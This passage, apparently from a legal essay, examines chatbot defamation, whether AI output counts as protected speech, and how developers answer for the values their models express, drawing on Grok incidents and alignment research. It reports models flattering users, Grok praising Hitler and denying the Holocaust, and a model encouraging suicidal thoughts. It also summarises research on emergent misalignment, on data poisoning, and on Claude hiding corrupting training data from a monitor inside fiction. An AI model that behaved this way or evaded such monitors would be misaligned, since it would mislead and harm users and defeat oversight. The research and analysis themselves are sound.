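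AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted on its own, but it creates no new liability. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it or weren't the only ones at fault. Marsh would still have to prove actual malice in California, and the company could still answer that none of its staff knew about the accusation. The law seems to allow that answer because it doesn't depend on the machine's independence.

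### One sentence under four rules

Suppose a company's chatbot tells a resident that Helen Marsh took bribes. Suppose also that a court has already accepted that the company published the statement and that readers would take it as fact. Marsh then sends the company proof that the statement is false, and two months later the chatbot repeats it to another resident.

| Rule | What she must prove about the company | The reply before her letter | The reply after her letter |
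|---|---|---|---|
| English common law after *Hulton v Jones*, before Parliament softened it | Nothing about intention or care | Liable | Liable |
| US negligence, if Marsh were a private person | It failed to take reasonable care | Depends on its testing and filters | Probably liable if it did nothing |
| US actual malice, since she holds office | Responsible people knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it | Very probably not liable | Possibly liable, if the letter reached and convinced someone who could act |
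| EU Product Liability Directive | That the product was defective, but no fault | No claim for her reputation | No claim for her reputation |

Under the actual malice rule, Marsh's claim depends almost entirely on what happened to the letter inside the company. To find that out, she would need a court order for the company's records, and she can seek one only if her claim survives a motion to dismiss.

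## Whether the output is anyone's protected speech

The actual malice rule comes from the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects "the freedom of speech" from the government. Since *Sullivan*, that protection has also applied against damages awarded by a court in a private lawsuit. A developer can therefore use the rule against Helen Marsh only if the chatbot's claim that she took bribes is speech. If it isn't, a state could make the developer pay for false accusations no matter how careful the developer had been.

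### Speakers and listeners

A free speech claim needs a person who wanted to speak or a person who wanted to listen. When a city makes a shopkeeper fix a faulty burglar alarm, it doesn't censor anyone, because nobody was using the alarm to say anything and nobody wanted to hear it.

The listener's rights alone can be enough to protect speech. In the 1960s the US Post Office held back foreign mail that it classed as communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont sued over a copy of the *Peking Review*. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down the law because it burdened the rights of the Americans receiving the mail, so it didn't have to decide whether publishers in Peking had any rights.

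In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Lemley, Henderson and Volokh (2023) are inclined to think that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. They accept that a program has no rights of its own, and rely on the rights of its developers and users.

Developers may be expressing themselves through their models. A company that trains its assistant not to endorse candidates or tell racist jokes makes choices like a magazine editor's. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, compares developers to publishers who set an editorial direction, though he grants that many particular outputs are unintended.

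Users may be the speakers, using the model as a tool the way a photographer uses a camera. If a resident has a chatbot draft a letter about Marsh to the newspaper and signs it, a law against using AI for such letters would restrict the resident's speech.

Users are also listeners, with a right to receive information. Lemley and colleagues think users' rights to speak and to listen probably matter more than the developer's rights. Users' rights also cover cases that the developer's rights don't. The Supreme Court has held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a Chinese developer might have none. Its American users, however, would be in much the same position as Lamont.

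The developer didn't choose the message that Marsh took bribes, and the user who asked about her wasn't trying to say it. The listener's right fits this case best, because the user wanted an answer.

### The argument that no one is speaking

Salib (2024) argues that when a model produces text, "no one thereby communicates", or at least no one with First Amendment rights. The developer can't mean everything the model writes, since it will generate arguments for almost any position on request. The user doesn't know what the answer will be, and the model has no rights.

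If a chatbot's output is protected speech, a law aimed at its message would normally face *strict scrutiny*, as AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* explains. The government would have to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it, and few laws pass that test. Salib concludes that laws on AI output belong in categories where the First Amendment gives weaker protection, but not that governments may do as they like.

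Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy reach a similar conclusion in a different way. According to Lawfare, a website about law and security, they argue that machine output lacks "speech certainty". In their view, a person has spoken only if they knew what they were saying when they said it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* reports that they would exclude the output of any system trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's parameters.

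This test seems too strict. Suppose an artist builds a machine that projects randomly assembled sentences onto a gallery wall overnight, and the city closes the exhibition because one of them called the mayor a crook. The city has interfered with the artist's expression, though the artist never saw the sentence. But the artist wanted to express the work as a whole, so it doesn't follow that the artist called the mayor a crook.

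TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argues in a court brief that language models lack human intent, and points out that copyright law denies protection to work with no human author. The comparison is weak because copyright is a reward for authors, whereas the First Amendment limits what governments can do. Reports by US government employees have no copyright either, but a law against reading them would violate the First Amendment.

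Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, replies that the link between current chatbots and human speech is unbroken, since people wrote the training text and write the prompts. He suggests that courts could examine how much of a model's training data is human-made and how many generations the rest is removed from human work. One odd result would be that two chatbots could give a voter the same accurate answer, but only one answer would be protected because the other model had learned from machine-written text.

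The listener's right is a better reply to Salib. If a government forbade chatbots to explain the case against a tax, voters would lose an argument they wanted to read, whether or not anyone was communicating it. The right can't cover everything people learn from, since astronomers learn from starlight and starlight isn't speech. But a chatbot's text has a meaning in English and can contain reasons, and a company offers it to readers. That seems enough to give them a claim, even if nobody meant the particular sentences.

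### Barrett on automated moderation

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies remove or rank posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority wrote that selecting and arranging other people's posts can be a form of expression.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed, but wrote separately about automation. If people at a company decide to exclude posts supporting some position and write an algorithm to find them, the algorithm only carries out their choice. She was less sure about owners who "hand the reins to an AI tool" and ask it to remove whatever is hateful. She asked whether any human being has chosen to exclude a point of view when a language model decides what counts as hateful. She left that open, but thought technology might "attenuate the connection" between removing a post and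 people's right to decide which ideas deserve expression.

Her doubts matter because, as The Volokh Conspiracy points out, she was one of only five justices who joined the majority opinion in full.

A platform owner who asks an AI tool to remove hateful posts chooses what kind of message to exclude but leaves the selection of posts to the tool. Human moderators given the same instruction also select the posts, but they use their own judgement and have First Amendment rights. With the AI tool, the only human judgement is in the instruction, so a ten-page definition of hatefulness would express much more of the owner's view than the single word "hateful".

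### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months on Character.AI talking to chatbots that play fictional characters, and was especially attached to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company that runs Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her claims, arguing that its users had a right to receive what the characters wrote.

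On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled that Character Technologies could rely on its users' rights. The Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men the law barred from buying weak beer, and she thought the company was in a similar position. But the company still had to show that the output was speech, and she found that it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech.

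The company had compared its chatbots to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that what mattered was *how* they were similar. The Supreme Court had protected games because they communicate ideas through things like dialogue and plot. She thought the chatbot's output was closer to the decisions of Barrett's AI tool than to the output of an algorithm carrying out a human choice. She was therefore "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage", and let most of Garcia's claims go ahead.

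Conway added in a footnote that a chatbot isn't a person and so has no constitutional rights. She cited a 1983 decision about Blackie, a cat in Georgia whose owners charged people to hear him talk and objected to buying a business licence. The appeals court remarked that Blackie could speak for himself, and refused to consider whether the licence violated his freedom of speech.

Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the footnote a strawman because nobody had claimed any rights for the chatbot. He also thinks that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only question for Conway was whose speech they were. The free speech organisation FIRE, in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), objects that Conway didn't consider everyone whose rights were at stake.

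Goldman's definition is too hasty. Someone who says "It's raining" to test a microphone has strung words together, but it isn't obvious that a law about microphone tests would restrict speech in the constitutional sense. His complaint about Barrett's opinion is stronger, because the opinion isn't binding law and was about removing people's posts, not writing replies. A chatbot that plays a character also has dialogue and something like a plot, which were among Conway's own reasons for treating games as protected.

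Conway didn't rule that chatbot output isn't speech, and she could have changed her mind after seeing evidence. Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, before any appeals court had decided the question, so other courts don't have to follow her ruling.

### An opinion that nobody held

German courts usually weigh free expression against other rights. In the case about Google's AI Overviews and the online bookshop, LG München I ruled that the claim that the shop was known for dubious business practices was an opinion, because its factual and evaluative parts were inseparable. The German constitution protects even groundless opinions, so the judges had to weigh Google's interest in expressing this one against the publishers' reputation.

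The judges gave Google's interest little weight. An AI had generated most of the opinion at issue, so they considered it the result of an algorithm, not the expression of a conviction that anyone had formed. In their view, offering AI search was mainly a commercial activity, and at most secondarily a way of taking part in public debate. They thought the opinion deserved even less protection because it relied on a false claim that the publishers had links to certain dubious companies.

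In the written judgment, the judges accepted that Google, although a foreign company, can in principle rely on the constitutional free speech guarantee, and they weighed its interest in free expression. They also cited the guarantee when they refused to ban a conclusion that readers might draw from the overviews. The judgment therefore contradicts Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026), which reports that the court denied AI statements any free speech protection. PPC Land correctly describes the point about the algorithm as reducing the weight of Google's interest.

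*Speech without a Speaker*, a 2025 article on European constitutional law, considers whether a constitution covers AI output at all, and then whether such coverage would limit what lawmakers can do about it. The mistaken report conflates these two questions. In Munich, the constitution covered the overview, but this did not protect it.

It is hard to tell how much the missing conviction mattered, because the judges called the false factual basis decisive. A better test would be a case where an AI system drew a harsh conclusion from true facts.

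The reasoning is also puzzling because the court defined an opinion by the speaker's subjective attitude to what is said, but then found that nobody had formed the conviction. The judges could answer that they classify a statement by how a reasonable audience would understand it, and consider the speaker's conviction only when weighing the interests. Even so, advertising copywriters and debaters often defend positions they don't hold, and they don't normally lose protection for it. The overview differs because nobody at Google had wanted to say it, so the ban took little away from anyone there.

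It could still deprive readers of information. The same article of the German constitution protects people's right to inform themselves from generally accessible sources. The judges didn't discuss that right when weighing this opinion. Readers had little to gain from a false accusation against a bookshop, but they would lose more if the same reasoning led to the removal of an accurate warning about fraud.

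### "Our speech" and "no one said this"

A company may tell a legislature that its chatbot's replies are the company's protected speech, and then tell Marsh that nobody at the company said she took bribes. These two claims are often compatible.

Lawyers may argue in the alternative, for instance that a reply isn't the company's statement but would be protected if it were. A company can also claim protection for a statement while denying that it knew what was wrong with it, as *The New York Times* did successfully in *Sullivan* over an advertisement that its staff hadn't written. OpenAI is making a similar pair of arguments, which could both be true, about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack is contesting the company's First Amendment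 defence. In what appears to be the same case, OpenAI says it couldn't have known what he was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Other pairs of claims are harder to combine:

| To gain protection | To avoid liability to Marsh | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|
| "We chose how our assistant talks about politicians" | "Nobody here chose the sentence about Marsh" | Yes |
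| "Our users have a right to read its replies" | "We didn't say what is in them" | Yes, if text that nobody meant can be speech |
| "The reply about Marsh expresses our view" | "We never said that" | No |
| "We carefully control what it says about officials" | "We can't control what it says about officials" | No |

The first pair is consistent because one claim is about a disposition and the other is about a sentence. A developer that trains its assistant to be blunt about politicians has made an editorial choice, and can object if a government orders it to make the assistant flattering. Like the artist with the projector, it needn't have chosen any particular sentence. But its protection should cover only what it chose. An order to stop telling people that Marsh took bribes leaves the assistant free to be blunt about her voting record, so it barely restricts what the developer wanted to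 express. The developer is also responsible for the choice it claims. If its own tests showed that bluntness made false accusations more common, it can't treat those accusations as unrelated to its editorial policy.

Character Technologies used something like the second pair. Goldman compares its argument to the passive voice, because it claimed a right for listeners without saying who had created the content. He thinks this left the company free to deny, in a defamation case, that it is a publisher. The position is coherent, but it gives a developer less protection than the developer may hope for, because a company can publish an accusation without having meant it. The listener's right may protect the reply from a ban, but it doesn't show that the reply has no publisher.

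Google came close to the third pair in Munich when it told the court that the overviews weren't its assertions and that it hadn't adopted their contents. Judges are unlikely to give much weight to a company's interest in expressing a sentence it has disowned.

In the fourth pair, the company contradicts itself about the facts. If it persuades one court that a new law would disrupt its detailed rules on accusations of crime, Marsh can use those rules as evidence of what the company could have done for her. American courts can also stop a party that won a case on one version of the facts from relying on the opposite version later.

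A company that claims the output as its own speech can also lose its immunity under Section 230, which covers only content from someone else. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of a dangerous challenge. A federal appeals court reasoned from *Moody* that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so the immunity didn't cover them. Huddleston (2026), in *New Moderator's Dilemma*, worries that this turns a victory for free speech into a source of liability. TikTok reasonably answered that it selected videos that other people had made, much as an anthology's editor chooses poems without writing them. The developer of Marsh's chatbot can't make this distinction, because nobody outside the company supplied the accusation.

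## Accountability for the values a model expresses

Helen Marsh can quote the sentence that wronged her and prove it false. Suppose another resident notices that the chatbot's replies are faintly contemptuous whenever people ask about local government. They hint that councillors are in office for personal gain and advise users to assume the worst about planning decisions. No reply names anyone, and a newspaper columnist could have written any of them. The resident objects to a value that the chatbot expresses, though no single sentence may be enough to show it.

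### A pattern that no reader sees

Contempt for councillors in general has no obvious victim. English and American courts normally reject defamation claims by members of a large group unless readers would think the words referred to the claimant in particular, so Marsh couldn't sue over it. Much of it is also opinion, such as "Politicians deserve less trust than they get", which can't be false, so the developer can't correct it the way it could correct a claim about bribes.

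A value also shows mainly as a pattern across many replies. In an invented case, the chatbot treats ambition as a fault in 60 of every 1,000 replies about women on the council and in 30 of every 1,000 about men. A user who reads one such reply sees a remark that might be fair. Someone has to compare thousands of replies to find that women get such remarks twice as often, and the developer is usually best placed to do that. A letter of complaint is weaker here than in Marsh's case because its writer has only a suspicion and a few examples.

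The developer might answer that a program has no values. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) avoids that dispute by defining a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply to a subjective question. The researchers judge this from the replies and make no claim about what the model is like inside. On this definition, the resident can complain about the chatbot's contempt for councillors even if the chatbot feels none.

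### How values get into a model

Developers set some of a model's values in writing. For example, a developer may write in a model specification that the model should assume users have good intentions, then grade the model's replies against that document during training.

Human ratings can give a model values that nobody wrote down or asked for. Suppose raters compare pairs of replies, and each prefers the more flattering one only 55% of the time. In a common form of training on such ratings, the ideal result multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by (0.55/0.45) raised to the power 1/β, where β is a setting that holds the model close to its starting point. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a model that flattered users in 10% of its replies would do so in about 45%.

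Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

A deployer's instructions can be very short, and they change a model's behavior faster than training does because they take effect as soon as someone saves them. In an interview about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute journalism school, says that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how such systems respond (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

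### Bad advice about cars

Values can also come from training that seems to have nothing to do with them. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model also began to recommend violence and argue for the end of humanity. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, meaning that training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones.

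In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested how far the effect extends. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. They trained each copy of the model on one set of answers, then gave it 44 test prompts, most of them on other subjects. Only the copies trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. When a user wanted to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

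Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the model. They used a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into about 2.1 million patterns, and found ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most influential was associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. This suggests that the model had learned to write as a certain kind of character, but Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) write in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the cause is still contested.

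A developer who notices the effect can reverse it with little further training. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to restore a model that had been trained on insecure code. The effect may also be rarer in ordinary training than in these experiments, which used deliberately bad answers. When Wang and colleagues trained models on human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

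The strength of the effect is harder to predict. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selected 5% of a set of harmful examples produced misaligned replies up to 60% of the time, while a different 5% produced them only 20% of the time. Screening the examples is not a complete defence. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude to produce training examples that would corrupt a small experimental model without setting off a monitor like the ones Anthropic uses. Claude could practise against the monitor and eventually succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The test was deliberately one-sided, and Anthropic has other defences. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that, in small models, harmful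 examples with little effect on their own could create a hidden tendency when mixed with clean ones. Even a developer that has inspected its training data carefully therefore still needs to test what the model says.

### Three thousand values in a week

Huang and colleagues at Anthropic measured the values Claude expressed to real users. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement more than facts. To protect users' privacy, a Claude model read the conversations and labelled the values in the replies. People who checked a sample agreed with the labels 98.8% of the time.

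The study found 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%), which are roughly what Anthropic trains for. Values such as "dominance" and "amorality" were rare. Most of these appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, which would be around 31 conversations each. Huang and colleagues passed some of them to Anthropic's safety teams as possible *jailbreaks*, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its training.

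It isn't always clear whose value a reply expresses. When a user had expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one about 20% of the time if it was supporting the user, and 1.2% of the time if it was strongly resisting them. Anthropic is more plausibly responsible for how readily Claude agrees, and for which values it won't echo, than for each value it repeats. If a user praises thrift and Claude does too, it would be odd to say that Anthropic favours thrift.

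The method has two weaknesses as a check on a developer. First, a Claude model graded Claude models and might share their blind spots, though it might also understand them better. Second, the method requires records of real use, so it can't detect a bad value before release, and outsiders can't repeat it without the developer's help.

### Four grades of choice

"Nobody chose it" is too blunt a description of a value, because a developer can be connected to one in several ways:

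| Grade | The developer's position | What it must answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Someone with the authority to decide wanted the model to express the value | The value itself |
| Foreseen | Staff expected the value, from tests or warnings, and went ahead | The decision to take the risk |
| Foreseeable | Nobody expected it, but reasonable testing would have revealed it | The missing tests |
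| Left uncorrected | Nobody could reasonably have expected it, but staff now know | What they did next, and how quickly |

If a developer has chosen a value, it should say so and defend it, and people can criticise the company for holding it. If the developer only foresaw that the model would express the value, critics can call the release reckless but can't fairly say that the company wanted the result. OpenAI's update that made its model flatter users comes close to this second case. By the company's own account, some testers said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and the company went ahead because users in trials seemed to like the model.

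A developer can reasonably be accused of negligence if it could have foreseen that its model would express a particular value. Merely leaving a value uncorrected is no reason to blame anyone for its first appearance, but the developer still owes people an explanation.

The grade of accountability for the same value can change as knowledge improves. Emergent misalignment surprised the people who first discovered it. A developer that trained a model on careless medical advice in late 2026 could hardly call the resulting misalignment unforeseeable, even if it couldn't have predicted how bad it would be.

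### Grok in May 2025

On 14 May 2025 a baseball podcast asked Grok's account on X for a player's statistics. Grok spent several hours that day bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). There is no evidence of such a genocide, but one reply, quoted by Czopek, called the claim "highly debated" while also mentioning that South African courts had rejected it.

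xAI explained that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 that morning. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and, according to the company, violated its policies and core values. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change had got around xAI's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, a website for sharing code, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team watch for bad answers around the clock.

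According to xAI, a person chose this message but didn't choose for it to appear in answers about baseball. It is harder to say whether the company chose it. If an employee acted against the rules, the case resembles that of a spokesperson who makes an unauthorised statement. But xAI had a warning in February, when users discovered an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who "pushed the change because they thought it would help". After that, xAI could have foreseen another unreviewed political instruction, so it must at least answer for its weak review process. It didn't name the person responsible for the May change, so outsiders can't judge how unauthorised that change was.

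In the same week, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" that about six million Jews had died in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI hadn't said whether the unauthorised change had caused this reply too. Nobody outside the company can grade the reply, because the grade depends on its cause, which only xAI could investigate.

### Sixteen hours in July

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. That weekend, the company updated Grok's published instructions to tell it to assume media viewpoints were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July Grok replied to an account named Cindy Steinberg, which had called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok linked the surname to anti-white activism. When asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler, and it called itself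 "MechaHitler". In another reply it recommended rounding people up and sending them to camps.

That evening Grok posted that its earlier replies had been "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". The next day Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The company's full explanation, published on Friday night, differed from both. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes it as blaming an update to code "upstream of the @grok bot" that had been active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model". xAI posted this explanation and its apology from Grok's own account, where the praise of Hitler had appeared on Tuesday. Readers had to infer from the word "we" that staff had probably written it.

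xAI had run *ablations*, which means removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour stops. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines it blamed. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values, and to reinforce whatever hatred was already in the thread.

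This explanation is more informative than most, but it doesn't support the claim that the model played no part. An ablation can show that the behaviour stops when a certain line is removed, but not that any model given that line would praise Hitler. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls the explanation a flimsy excuse and attributes the episode to Musk's efforts to build his politics into Grok. It also notes that the revised instructions still encouraged politically incorrect claims, provided Grok could back them with evidence.

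xAI chose a willingness to offend. There is no public evidence that anyone there wanted Grok to praise Hitler or expected it to, but the praise was foreseeable. The company had a bot that matched the tone of any thread, on a network where some threads are full of hatred, and had told it not to worry about giving offence. A tester who tried it on a few dozen extremist threads would very likely have seen the result. xAI is therefore open to a charge of negligence over the praise and has to defend the bluntness as its own decision. The two are connected, because a company that deliberately removes a restraint has more reason than usual to check what the restraint was holding back.

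### The Auschwitz post

On Monday 17 November 2025, Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were designed for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus", not for mass executions. More than a million people died at the camp, most of them Jews. *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'* reports that the post was still up on Wednesday evening, with a million views. Grok later wrote that the post was wrong and had been deleted, according to the German broadcaster DW.

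The post's false factual claim is also a standard way of expressing hostility to Jews, so fact and value are hard to separate here. Denying the Nazi crimes against humanity judged at Nuremberg has been a crime in France since 1990. The Paris prosecutor added Grok's comments to an existing investigation of X over its algorithms. The Times of Israel's *French authorities probing Grok AI over 'Holocaust-denying comments'* quotes the prosecutor's office as saying that it would also analyse how the AI worked.

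That analysis could matter a great deal, because French criminal law normally requires intent for an offence of this kind. If investigators found an instruction or a training decision that favoured Holocaust denial, they would have a person's choice to examine. Otherwise, the lack of intent would make it hard to convict anyone of denial.

Nothing public suggests that anyone at xAI chose or foresaw the post. Still, another falsehood about the Holocaust was foreseeable after Grok's output cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll in May and praised Hitler in July. The post is the clearest example of a value left uncorrected. A single public post is easy to find and delete, unlike a tendency spread over private conversations, and a team watching Grok's answers around the clock should have found one with a million views in less than two days.

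The investigation has since grown. Police searched X's Paris offices in February 2026, and Musk didn't appear when prosecutors summoned him for questioning on 20 April. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that investigating judges took over the case in May. The prosecutor asked them to place X, xAI, Musk and X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino under formal investigation, which precedes any decision to hold a trial. Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*, reports that the head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section published a book in September repeating the demand that Musk be placed under formal investigation. The judges don't seem to have announced a decision by early December 2026. The case also covers other matters, such as alleged manipulation of X's algorithms, so a decision to proceed wouldn't necessarily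 concern the Auschwitz post.

### What 3,000 clean replies rule out

An outside auditor could look for unwanted values before anyone complains. Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 replies at random from a chatbot's normal use and finds none that praises a mass murderer. If the true rate of such replies is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*) raised to the power 3,000. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of replies.)

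Because 0.1% of 10 million replies is 10,000, an audit that found nothing is compatible with 10,000 replies praising mass murderers. To lower the limit to 100 replies in 10 million, the auditor would need a clean sample of about 300,000 replies. Most of the unwanted values in Anthropic's study had a rate of about 0.01%, and a sample of 3,000 would miss a value that rare 74% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every instance. If the program that checks the replies catches only half of the instances, the limit doubles to 20,000.

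Auditors can do better by checking the subjects where trouble is likely. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is about the Second World War, or 10,000 of the 10 million. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about three of them. If the auditor instead checks 3,000 replies on that subject and finds nothing, the limit is 0.1% of 10,000, or about 10 replies. But this check doesn't cover replies on other subjects, and in July Grok praised Hitler in a thread about a flood.

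A slant is harder to measure than an outrageous reply because the auditor has to compare two rates. If a chatbot criticises one party's councillors in 10% of replies and the other's in 12%, an auditor needs about 3,800 replies on each party for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Auditors may also need to test long conversations, because one-question tests would miss problems that develop over many turns. In one test by Lu and colleagues, a Llama model drifted away from its assistant persona during a long conversation with a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

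A regulator who knows only that a model is "2% misaligned" knows little about whom it might harm. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then used 3,202 test items to check for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate misbehaved in very different ways.

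An audit also describes the system only as it was when the auditor tested it. The code that xAI blamed in July was active for 16 hours, so even an excellent report on Grok finished that Monday could have been out of date on Tuesday.

### A specification as a promise

Holding a company to its own published specification is appealing because the company wrote the standard. The specification can be treated as a promise about how the model will behave, whether or not it makes the model's outputs the company's own statements. Similarly, a restaurant that advertises nut-free food has made a promise about what it serves.

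But specifications don't always give a clear answer. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) randomly paired values from the list in Anthropic's study and had models write requests that set the two values against each other. One asked for a thrilling story, with no moral lesson, about 14-year-old shoplifters. After removing near-duplicates, they put about 300,000 requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored how far each reply favoured each value, from 0 to 6. The models diverged widely in more than 70,000 cases.

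Zhang and colleagues then checked replies from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. The judges found problems with all five replies in 0.7% of cases where the replies were similar, and in 9.7% of cases where the models disagreed strongly. If five different replies all break the rules, the rules may be at fault, and some of the rules did conflict. When someone who may be a researcher asks a risky question, answering can violate a safety rule, and refusing can violate the rule to "assume best intentions".

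The judges, three leading models of the time, also disagreed with one another. One flagged 48% of the replies, while the other two each flagged about 36%. On average, two judges agreed about 72% of the time. If they had flagged replies at random at these rates, they would have agreed 52% of the time, so their agreement was about 42% of the way from chance to perfect. A court would struggle to enforce a promise that careful readers interpret so differently, although human lawyers might agree more often than these models did.

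Whether a refusal violates a model's specification can depend on interpretation. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation because the specification told models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion, and vaccine safety has become politically controversial. But controversy doesn't change the medical evidence. The better argument for writing the essay is that a user may want to see the case for a view that is wrong. The specification would have to make clear whether that is allowed.

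Consumer protection law already deals with broken promises. American law forbids companies to mislead reasonable consumers about things that matter to their choices. In the European Union, a company can also break the law by violating a code of conduct it has publicly agreed to follow, but only if the commitment is firm and others can verify it. A court might not treat a specification as a code of conduct, since it mostly describes the model's behaviour and not the company's. Still, it is sensible to require that commitments be firm and verifiable. Musk's description of Grok 4 as "maximally truth-seeking" is too vague to enforce, but an investigator could check whether xAI kept its promise that employees couldn't change Grok's instructions without review.

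Consumer law protects customers, but the people Grok insulted in July may not have been customers of xAI. It may also discourage companies from publishing a specification, because a company that publishes none has none to violate. Requiring companies to publish one would remove that incentive, though they might then write it as vaguely as possible.

### Incident reports and corrections

An incident report is written after a failure, so it can reveal a cause that no audit would find. xAI's July statement is a useful example because it gave the failure's duration, its mechanism and the three lines of instructions suspected of causing it. It didn't make clear who had written those lines or whether anyone had reviewed them. A regulator that required incident reports could ask for those facts, which distinguish a chosen value from a foreseeable one.

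The statement also raises doubts about xAI's earlier promise to publish Grok's instructions. The lines the company blamed aren't the ones reporters had quoted from the published version. If old code was adding lines the public couldn't see, the published version gave a false picture of what Grok had been told. An auditor with access to the running system could easily compare the published instructions with those Grok actually received.

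After an incident, correcting a value is less straightforward than correcting a false statement, because the company has to change a tendency and then show that it has changed. The company could report how often the model expressed the value on the same test questions before and after the change, along with the sample size. In the invented case, a statement that the company values equality would not correct the problem if the chatbot still criticised women's ambition twice as often as men's.

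A duty to correct applies at every grade, so the company can't avoid it by showing that nobody intended or foresaw the value. But the duty begins only once someone has noticed the pattern, which users can seldom do.

The European Union's Digital Services Act already combines several of these tools. It requires very large platforms such as X to assess and reduce the risks that their services create for society, and to pay for independent audits. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examines the EU's response to another Grok scandal, in which users had the chatbot generate sexualised images of real people, including children. She asks what regulators will achieve against more contested content if they can't enforce the law in a case like this. Her doubt applies even more to the values a chatbot expresses, because contempt for councillors, unlike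 those images, isn't plainly illegal.

### When officials object to a viewpoint

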